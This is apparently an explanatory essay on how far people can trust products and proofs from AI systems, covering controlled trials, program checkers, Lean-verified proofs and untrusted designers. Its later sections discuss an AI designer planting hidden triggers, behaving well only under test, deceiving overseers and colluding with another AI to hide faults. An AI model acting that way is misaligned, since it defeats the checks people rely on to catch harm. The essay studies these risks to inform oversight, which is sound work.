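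An AI search improves whatever score its designers give it, so people can easily mistake a high score for evidence that an AI-designed product works. For example, a search that rewards molecules for binding tightly to a protein will find molecules that bind tightly, but even a thousand such successes would not show that the molecules make patients better.

### Why a controlled trial is stronger than a string of successes

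Before CAST, drug companies had records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) reports that these records gave no indication of the serious effect that the trial found in a group about a quarter of the size. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease, but such data could not show whether the drugs were killing more people than they saved.

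A doctor who gave one of these drugs to 100 patients like those in CAST would see about 92 of them alive ten months later, which looks like a good result. Without the drug, about 96 or 97 would have been alive, but the doctor cannot see that. People who have had heart attacks sometimes die, so each death seems to be explained by the patient's heart disease, and each survivor seems to be a success for the drug.

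Comparing treated patients with untreated ones helps only if the two groups were alike to begin with:

observed difference = effect of the treatment + difference the groups would have shown anyway

Doctors tend to give a risky drug to patients who seem strong enough to take it. Those patients would have done better anyway, which can hide the drug's harm. When chance decides who gets the drug, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody has thought of. They can still differ by luck, but statisticians can calculate how likely a given result would be by luck alone. If the CAST drugs had had no effect, the chance of 63 or more of the 89 deaths falling in the drug group would have been about one in 10,000.

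A trial has other advantages over a collection of successes. The researchers decide in advance what to count, and they count everyone who entered, so failures stay in the record. Véliz and colleagues describe a harm that would otherwise be almost invisible. Suppose an algorithm recommends surgery for a tumour that would never have caused trouble. The patient recovers and everyone records a cure. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment, and that Durán and Jongsma's indicators cannot. Durán can reply that the social indicators now include clinical trials, but then the trial is the indicator that detects the overtreatment, and a system that scores well on all the others still needs one.

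In *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) accept the result of CAST but argue that doctors have applied it too broadly. Most of the trial's patients had had a heart attack within the previous 30 days, and many had weakened hearts. In one later study of people with stable heart disease, 9.1 percent of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3 percent of similar patients on other rhythm drugs. Flecainide may be safe for such patients, or doctors may have given it to the healthier ones in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Karakasis and colleagues say these findings justify new studies but should not yet change practice.

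Some claims can be tested without a randomised trial. Engineers testing an amplifier on a bench need no control group, because they know the signal would not get stronger without the amplifier. A control group becomes important when good results would often occur anyway. Most cars avoid hitting pedestrians on most days, whatever radar they have, so a million safe journeys with the new amplifier chip would be less informative than a trial that randomly assigned cars the new chip or the old one. Even that trial would cover only the types of car and the length of time it included, and Eamon Duede, among others, doubts that past success can justify trust in new kinds of cases.

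### From justified belief to justified action

A process that is usually right can still make a few terrible mistakes. Paul Humphreys, who coined the term "epistemic opacity", argued in 2020 that a single serious enough error can be a reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. For example, a program that matches faces to crime scenes might be right thousands of times and then help convict an innocent person.

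*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers that people should first find out whether the error was random. If it does not recur when they run the program again under similar conditions, it may have been bad luck, and the program may still be reliable. If it does recur, they should look for an indicator that was missing or unsuitable. In Durán's example, a program called NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had checked whether the program could distinguish her prescriptions from theirs.

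This advice is useful for investigating an error, but only after the harm is done. Software usually gives the same answer to the same input, so running it again will rarely show that an error was random. Some mistakes are also too harmful to make even once, random or not. The deeper problem is that a success rate counts all errors equally, while a person who has to act must give some errors more weight than others.

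The difference is easy to put into numbers. Let p be the probability that a result is right, B the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and H the harm of acting on it if it is wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means that

p > H / (B + H)

If the harm from acting on a wrong result equals the benefit from acting on a right one, acting is justified when the result is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the result has to be more than 99 percent likely to be right. Someone can therefore be justified in believing a result that is 95 percent likely to be right and still be wrong to act on it.

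Durán and Jongsma accept that physicians can be justified in trusting a reliable algorithm's results without being justified in acting on them. Ganapini (2021), in a summary also titled *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, distinguishes believing what a system reports from treating it as a sufficient reason for a decision. In Durán and Jongsma's example, an algorithm warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. A more accurate algorithm would narrow their disagreement, but they would still have to decide which risk to take, and the parents may have views about that too.

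Smart and colleagues think that an algorithm used for decisions with serious consequences for people needs a moral "wrapper" of human procedures. Someone affected by a decision must be able to challenge it, new information must be able to overturn it, and particular people must be answerable for it. They discuss COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. A prisoner cannot argue with the score or tell the program about a change in circumstances, so a court that simply follows the score denies the prisoner a chance to be heard, which an accurate score does not replace.

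For a drug or a car part, the equivalent would be a named official who approves it, a way for users to report failures, and the power to withdraw it. These procedures would make mistakes easier to correct and give injured people someone to hold responsible, but they would not make the product more reliable. They can also fail in practice. Véliz and colleagues point out that people tend to trust automated advice too much, and an official who approves whatever the system recommends adds very little protection.

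The heart drugs encainide and flecainide had most of these safeguards. A regulator had approved them, qualified doctors prescribed them, and both the regulator and the doctors could be held to account. Even so, nobody knew the drugs were causing deaths until researchers gave half the patients in a trial a placebo and compared deaths in the two groups.

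## The view that each result should be checked on its own

Doctors needed a trial with well over a thousand patients to learn that encainide and flecainide were killing people. A person can find out within minutes whether some other kinds of result are right, without needing to know how the producer arrived at them or how often the producer has been right before.

Factoring is the standard example. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the two factors. Anyone can check them by multiplying with pencil and paper, and the check would be just as convincing if the factors had come from a known liar or an AI system.

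Multiplying two proposed factors together confirms that they are factors, but showing that neither can be split further takes a separate test. Some claims have no known check of this kind, such as the claim that a chip layout is the best possible one. Researchers dispute whether checking a result is generally easier than producing it, but where it is much easier, people can accept a result from a source they do not trust.

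### Checking a program's answer

Suppose an AI system writes a program that multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers, faster than any earlier program, and nobody understands its method. The program takes two matrices, A and B, and returns a third, C, which should equal A × B. If each matrix has n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, so repeating the whole calculation would waste the time that the new program saved. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper test:

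1. Flip a coin n times to make a random column of zeros and ones, called r.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ. If they match, repeat the test with new coin flips.

A correct C always passes, because multiplying r by B and then by A gives the same column as multiplying it by A × B. Each round takes at most 3n² multiplications. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this is 3 million multiplications instead of a billion.

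An incorrect C passes each round with a probability of at most one half. Suppose a single number in the second column of C is wrong. The error affects the test only if the second coin flip gave a 1, which happens half the time. Several errors in a row of C may cancel each other out, but they cannot do so both when a particular flip gives 0 and when it gives 1, if the number in that column is wrong. So, after k rounds,

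probability that a wrong answer passes ≤ (1/2)^k

Twenty rounds reduce this to about one in a million, at 6 percent of the cost of the schoolbook calculation.

Freivalds's bound depends on the coin flips, so it holds for any input and any program, even one written to deceive, provided that the program has to return C before it can learn r. A success rate from a track record describes how the program did on past inputs, so it may be misleading if the next input is unusual.

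Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this approach into a general theory of program checking in 1989. Their checker receives a program and an input. It must almost always accept the program's answer if the program is right on every input, and almost always report a fault if the answer to this particular input is wrong. If the answer is right but the program would fail on some other input, the checker may do either. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be faster than any known program for solving the problem. This rules out a checker that just solves the problem again with a second program, which might repeat the first one's mistake.

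A checker that rejects a wrong answer does not supply the right one. An accountant can run another program overnight, but a flight computer needs a usable answer within milliseconds, so its designers would also have to provide a slower or simpler method they already trust.

### Questioning a more powerful computer

For harder problems, the person checking an answer may need to ask questions about it. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which someone with an ordinary computer and random numbers questions a prover who may have unlimited computing power and may be dishonest.

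Suppose a company tells a customer that two networks, each with 1,000 points joined by lines, are different in the sense that no renumbering of the points would turn one into the other. There are too many renumberings for the customer to try, so the customer secretly flips a coin to choose one of the networks, renumbers its points at random, and asks the company which network it was. A company with enough computing power can always tell if the networks are different. If they are the same apart from the numbering, the renumbered copy contains no clue and the company has to guess. When the test is repeated 20 times, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. The customer can therefore become almost certain that the networks differ without learning how. Blum and Kannan used this exchange in one of their checkers, with the program under test in place of the company.

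In 1990 researchers found a way to check enormous sums. Suppose the company says it has added up the values of a formula with 100 variables for every combination of zeros and ones. There are about 10^30 combinations, so the customer cannot repeat the addition. The customer can instead deal with the variables one at a time:

1. The company sends a short formula that shows how the total depends on the first variable, with all the others already added up.
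2. The customer puts 0 and then 1 into the short formula and confirms that the two results add up to the claimed total.
3. The customer picks a random number from a huge range and puts it into the short formula. The company now has to justify that value in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After the last variable, the customer puts all the random numbers into the original formula and compares the result with the company's final claim.

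If the total was false, the company can pass the second step only by sending a false formula. Two different formulas of this kind give the same value at only a few points, at most three if no variable is raised to a power higher than three. A random number will therefore almost always leave the company with another false claim to justify, until the customer can check the remaining claim by direct calculation. If the random numbers are chosen from about 2^61 possibilities, a false total would pass with a probability of at most about 300/2^61, which is less than one in a thousand trillion.

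Adi Shamir built on this method to show that an ordinary computer can check any answer that another computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, even if finding it took longer than the age of the universe. But the prover may need far more computing power to answer the questions than to find the result. Someone who reads the exchange afterwards cannot be sure the customer's choices were random, so each new person has to ask their own questions or rely on cryptographic methods that replace the random choices.

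### What a proof checker examines

A formal proof is easier to share because it is a file that anyone can check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular system for this among mathematicians. People or AI systems write a proof in Lean's language, and Lean turns it into a detailed record of logical steps. Lean's small core, the kernel, checks that each step follows from earlier ones under a fixed set of rules. This check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why they thought it would work.

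On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points control how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof had about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. There was no paper to read instead. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

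Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one written by AI: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or relies on a fault in the checker. Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a person who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

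### What people still have to read

For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short. Where s is a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, it amounts to this:

if zeta(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The Riemann hypothesis excludes the negative even numbers, which are known zeros of the zeta function. The condition s ≠ 1 is included because zeta has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the formal definition has to assign one.

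A reader also has to know that "zeta" in the code means the real zeta function. The definition comes from Mathlib, not from Alpöge. By Hales's count, more than 700 people have contributed over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems to this shared library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit this proof.

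The third thing to read is the list of axioms, the assumptions that the proof uses without proving. Lean would accept a one-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis from someone who had added the hypothesis as an axiom. Alpöge's theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ordinary mathematics in Lean routinely uses.

A small slip in a statement can change its meaning. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a version about all natural numbers fails when a, b and c are all zero. Lean would never accept a proof of this false version, but it would accept a proof of a statement that somebody had accidentally made easier than the one intended.

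Many statements are also much longer than Riemann's. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that the code for around 38 of those 290 did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

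A formal proof also does not show that a written version of the argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not match its written proof. The theorem can still be true, but an engineer who wanted to reuse a step from the written proof would have to check that step separately.

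### Who checked the Riemann proof

Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished most of the checks by the evening of the day Alpöge released the proof. The times in the table come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Check | Purpose | Finished on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Find gaps and errors in the code | 16:43 |
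| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Confirm the logical steps using only the trusted core | about 18:17 |
| Check the whole proof with nanoda, a separate checker | Guard against a fault in Lean's kernel | 19:05 |
| Check it with con-leche, another separate checker | Guard against faults in both of the others | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | Confirm that the code proves the right theorem | 21:19 |
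| Check every file with lean4lean, a third separate checker | Guard against faults in the other checkers | about 21:55 |

All six checks passed. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Five files exceeded lean4lean's normal step limit and passed when Sutherland raised it. The checkers worked on an exported copy that contained only the logical steps, so any harmful code in the original files could not have interfered with them. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code.

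In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo that also found no errors. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Both published their records, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the work without Claude. This matters because Anthropic's AI had also found the proof, so it would be reasonable to hesitate over checks that relied on Claude Code.

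On the day Alpöge's proof came out, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human in the traditional way. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours. Those readers had to look for mistakes in the argument itself, whereas people could accept Alpöge's proof before anyone understood it.

### Whether to trust the checkers

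Checking each result requires a trustworthy checker, and proof checkers are programs that can have bugs. In July 2026 a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, attributes this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lawrence Paulson, creator of the rival system Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught such an error after the main kernel missed it. A few days later, however, de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI had found more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

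According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people found very few serious bugs in Lean's checkers for many years, until AI systems became good at finding them. Breitner responded by building con-leche, a checker, with Claude's help. It has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is free of contradictions. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but a fault in the software that translates it into machine instructions could still cause an error. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) therefore recommends also using con-ron, a version in another programming language that relies on different translation software. Con-leche is not completely independent of Lean's own kernel, because that kernel checked its proof. This is a good reason to keep using the checker nanoda as well.

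Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that people have checked in Lean, but he argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that his belief is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman is right that most people have to take the checkers' reliability on trust. People who want to check each result therefore still rely on a track record, but it is the checker's record instead of the designer's. This is usually better, because a few small programs check every Lean proof and experts can concentrate on finding faults in them, while a new AI designer may work differently on each problem.

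Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof, and released the new version on 25 November. Its most compact form proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that six different kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The shorter version added little certainty, because the first had already passed, but it made the proof easier to store, recheck and study. People were still far from understanding it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, and still relied on 13 statements it had not fully proved.

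### The Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians had to judge an earlier proof that was too long for people to check and had no formal version. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramids in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fill about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined some 250 pages of argument with computer calculations too large for anyone to follow by hand. After several years of work, a panel of 12 referees concluded that they were 99 percent certain the proof was right but could not confirm all of the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005.

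Hales was not satisfied with 99 percent certainty, so in 2003 he started a project to write a formal proof. The team finished in August 2014, 16 years after the original announcement. According to Hales, the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

The Riemann proof is 34 times as long as Hales's, yet the Lean community certified it in a day. This comparison exaggerates how much faster checking has become, because Hales's team had to write their formal proof by hand, while Alpöge's was already in Lean when it was released. The bigger change is in how quickly formal proofs can be written. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had produced 13 million lines in 11 days. When the company asked Buzzard to look at it, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.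 A check that takes little effort compared with 20 years of work can still require more than an ordinary computer.

### When the answer key is wrong

People check many scientific results against an expert's answer, a much less secure method than formal proof. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day to solve. The answers are numerical, so a computer can mark them, and they are hard to guess.

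The best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 when it could search the web. Its score first seemed lower because several more of its answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time.

Comparing the numbers was easy, but when the AI and the expert disagreed, somebody still had to find out which was wrong. If both had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. This was a real possibility because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. Two questions also left some conventions open, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer.

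Where possible, it is better to test an answer against the problem itself. For example, someone can check a proposed solution to an equation without an expert's answer by putting it back into the equation, much as Cole's audience could multiply the factors. This shows only that the equation has been solved, but physicists may have chosen the wrong equation for the material or star they want to describe.

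### From the description to the device

Engineers face the same problem when they use a proof to argue that a product is safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed it for the software that controls aircraft and industrial plants. They saw two difficulties. A proof may contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to make these much less common, as proof checkers since have. More fundamentally, a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

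In other fields, engineers allow for such differences by adding a safety margin, such as by making a bridge stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that this is hard with software, because there is often no clear equivalent of the load on a bridge.

Later tests of CompCert, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a processor, showed both the value of a proof and its limits. CompCert has a formal proof that its translations keep the original program's meaning. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and several other translators on randomly generated programs. In the stage that CompCert's proof covered, they found mistakes in the other translators but found none in CompCert. They did find mistakes in a part of CompCert outside the proof, and its formal description of one processor had left out a limit on the size of a number.

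The gap is wider for physical products. An engineer could use Maxwell's equations to check that one of the Princeton layouts should amplify a signal as much as its specification requires, without understanding why the layout works. But the calculation would assume particular dimensions and electrical properties, and a factory might make the metal slightly too thick. Measuring the finished chip would reveal that error, but not how the chip will age. The difficulty starts earlier with a drug, because nobody can write a complete formal description of a patient's body.

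*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a plan for laboratories run by AI, uses this gap between description and reality to explain why AI systems working on their own have had their most convincing successes in mathematics and computing. A machine can check results in those fields, but in physics, chemistry and biology only measurement can settle whether a result matches reality. The paper's cautionary example is an automated laboratory that reported dozens of new compounds. Later analysis found that many were variants of known materials, and that the laboratory's automatic interpretation of its measurements fell below the standard of a human expert. The laboratory had measured its samples, but nobody had independently checked that interpretation before it announced the discoveries.

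For actions with serious consequences, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want people to consult measurements that the AI agent does not control. A car maker could do this by buying the amplifier chips through an ordinary supplier and having another laboratory test them. The AI system that designed the chips would not choose the samples, set up the instruments or process the readings.

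## The view that testing cannot clear a design from an untrusted designer

Buying the chips through an ordinary supplier stops the designer from tampering with the measurements. But the designer may still know roughly what a laboratory will measure, and may have made a chip that behaves well in those tests and badly elsewhere. A human or AI that might do this is a strategic designer. People who hold the most suspicious of the four views think more testing cannot make up for having nobody to vouch for a designer's aims.

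Volkswagen acted as a strategic designer when it gave its diesel cars software that recognised an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The laboratories measured emissions accurately, but only while the controls were fully on. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference by fitting instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and American regulators made the deception public in September 2015.

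### Why a clean record says less about a strategic designer

Engineers can usually assume that a fault will show up by chance if they test often enough. Suppose an AI agent has designed the controller for a car's radar, and the car maker considers three possibilities. The controller may be sound, it may have an accidental fault that makes one use in 100 go wrong, or it may contain a hidden trigger that shuts it down when it receives a particular pattern of radio pulses. The controller then passes 1,000 tests. The car maker updates the probability of each possibility by multiplying it by the chance that such a controller would pass all 1,000 tests, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. The starting probabilities here are invented.

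| Possibility | Probability before testing | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 89% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Accidental fault | 10% | 0.004% | 0.0005% |
| Hidden trigger | 1% | almost 100% | 1.1% |

The tests have practically ruled out the accidental fault but not the trigger, and another million tests would not change that. If the trigger is one particular sequence of 64 bits, a laboratory that tried a billion sequences per second would need about 585 years to try them all.

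A long record of good work by the same designer has a similar weakness, because a strategic designer can work honestly for years and cheat only when a job is worth it. The final probability of a trigger therefore depends almost entirely on how likely the designer was to plant one. A car maker cannot assume that likelihood is zero, because researchers have seen AI systems deceive people, both in experiments and in real use.

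### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the best-known version of this view in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why he expects AI that is much more intelligent than people to kill everyone.

In item 29, Yudkowsky argues that people cannot tell by inspecting an AI system's output, such as a drug formula, whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences depend on how the real world works, which nobody fully understands. In item 36, he compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they have never heard of.

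Item 30 is about using an AI's output to carry out a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI. If people cannot already do this themselves, a plan that works must use facts they don't know, so they cannot work out everything the plan would do. If they could, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that no output is both powerful enough for a pivotal act and possible for humans to check before they use it. Item 31 adds that an AI may choose its visible behaviour to deceive people, including about how intelligent it is.

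Yudkowsky does not claim that any of this is impossible in principle. According to MIRI's list, people could work out how to make such an AI safe if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky worries that the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again. He also thinks there is little time to prepare, because he expects that about two years after one developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. With most technologies, people can recover from a failure. A car maker can recall a bad radar, and regulators can withdraw a drug that has killed some of its users. The argument applies more strongly to something like an engineered microbe that spreads by itself, which nobody could recall.

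Item 30 also concludes too quickly that people cannot check a plan if they cannot foresee everything it will do. The Lean community certified Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 before anyone understood it, because proof checkers could confirm that every step followed. Yudkowsky could answer that a proof only has to be valid, while a plan carried out in the world has effects that nobody thought to include in a specification. AI safety researchers disagree about how many important results are like the proof and how many are like the plan.

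### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many people believe that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, and some cite the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP as support. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), argued in 2022 that the conjecture gives this belief little support. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture implies that some of those solutions are hard to find, but it implies nothing about problems outside the class.

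Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and ends is enough. But in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

A buyer does not have to accept an arbitrary program, though. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied with the example of someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.000001 inches tall, the buyer could look for extremely precise instruments, but it is easier to ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one where the answer is obvious. Many websites already accept only a simple format that cannot do much harm, because it is hard to confirm that a visitor's web code is harmless.

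Christiano also argued from experience, in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. Scientists can review a paper in far less time than it took to write, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. If this holds for AI safety research too, AI systems could propose new methods and people could pick out the good ones. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth identifies this belief as the main source of his disagreement with Christiano.

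According to Wentworth, reviewing looks easy because reviewers face little penalty for missing things. If missing a mistake carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel qualified to review a paper. Christiano answered that nobody would feel qualified to write one either, and that overseeing AI only requires a meaningful chance of catching it when it cheats. This is a good answer when cheating has to happen repeatedly, but not when one success is enough to do irreversible harm. With a 30 percent chance of discovery each time, a designer who cheats on ten jobs has a 97 percent chance of being caught at least once.

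Some important properties are also hard to notice even when nobody is hiding them. Wentworth's example in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* is a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Amazon. Its single hose blows heated room air out of the window, so warm outside air leaks in to replace it. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and give it five stars. An engineer with a few thermometers could measure the lost cooling in an afternoon, so the example is good evidence that people often fail to check what matters but weaker evidence that they are unable to.

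A deliberately hidden fault is a harder problem. Wentworth points out that it is easier to write secure software than to confirm that another person's software is secure. Christiano agrees, and explains that an attacker can concentrate on hiding one fault while a defender has to search everywhere. But anyone who finds a fault can usually demonstrate it by exploiting it. Christiano therefore expects people to have AI systems search one another's work for faults, so that humans only have to confirm the faults they report. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, Christiano found that laypeople could soon recognise the trick after someone pointed it out.

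This approach works well for rejecting bad designs but less well for accepting good ones. If the searching AI reports nothing, the design may be safe, or the search may have missed something. A third possibility, from MIRI's list, is that the two AI systems are cooperating. Wentworth argues that people would mostly miss the faults that are hardest to recognise, so having few known examples is weak evidence that such faults are rare.

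Wentworth and Christiano agree that people can send back designs they cannot check. They disagree about how often the remaining designs would have important faults that are hard to see, and how successfully a clever designer could exploit that difficulty. Cryptography offers some evidence, because since the 1970s its users have had to decide whether to trust designs from people who knew more than they did about breaking codes.

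### The unexplained tables in DES

The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, scrambles a message with a secret key so that only someone with the key can read it. A team at IBM developed it around 1974 with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States. The US government adopted it in 1977. The complete method was public, including eight tables of numbers that each turn six bits into four. But the designers did not explain how they had chosen the numbers, and many people suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

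Outsiders could run DES, study its tables and try every attack they knew, and some worked out several of the rules behind the tables. But they could not test DES against an attack none of them had thought of.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published such an attack, differential cryptanalysis, in 1990. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker looks only at the difference between them. If a certain difference going into a table often produces one particular difference coming out, the attacker can predict how it will pass through the cipher and eventually work out the key.

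Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes an attack that takes a few minutes on a personal computer to break versions of DES with up to eight of its 16 rounds of scrambling. The full version is much harder to break. Biham and Shamir later estimated that an attacker would need the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages.

IBM had known about the attack by 1974. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that the team had chosen the tables to resist it. Don Coppersmith, who had helped to design them, also published the rules. One of them says that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight may produce the same output difference. The attacker's prediction for a single table therefore comes true at most a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently,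 then for a prediction that involves n tables,

probability that the whole prediction comes true ≤ (1/4)^n

For 20 tables, this is less than one in a trillion. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have revealed an attack that worked against many other ciphers.

Coppersmith had an interest in defending DES, but cryptographers could test his explanation by checking the tables against the published rules and trying the attack on DES with different tables. This evidence became available 13 to 17 years after the government adopted the standard. Until then, people who distrusted the tables had no way to find out that their suspicion was mistaken.

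The most serious weakness of DES, its 56-bit key, was visible from the start. Critics complained in the 1970s that a powerful computer could try every possible key. According to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, the government's version was stronger than the original design against differential cryptanalysis but weaker against such a brute-force search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key in 56 hours.

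### The constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

The unexplained numbers in Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a random-number generator, turned out very differently. Dual EC stretches a short secret number into a long sequence that should be impossible to predict. Computers use such sequences to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the sequence can often read the messages those keys protect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made Dual EC part of a standard in June 2006. The generator came from the NSA, but Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, found no public document from that time stating this.

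Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. It is easy to multiply such a point by a whole number, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. Leaving out some details, the generator does the following with its current secret number, s:

1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the result.
2. It multiplies P by s to get the next secret number.

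Whoever chose the points could have made them so that P = d × Q for a number d that they kept to themselves. They could then take the output from the first step and multiply it by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

This gives the attacker the generator's next secret number, from which they can compute all its later output. The generator leaves 16 bits out of each output, but the attacker only has to try the 65,536 possible values.

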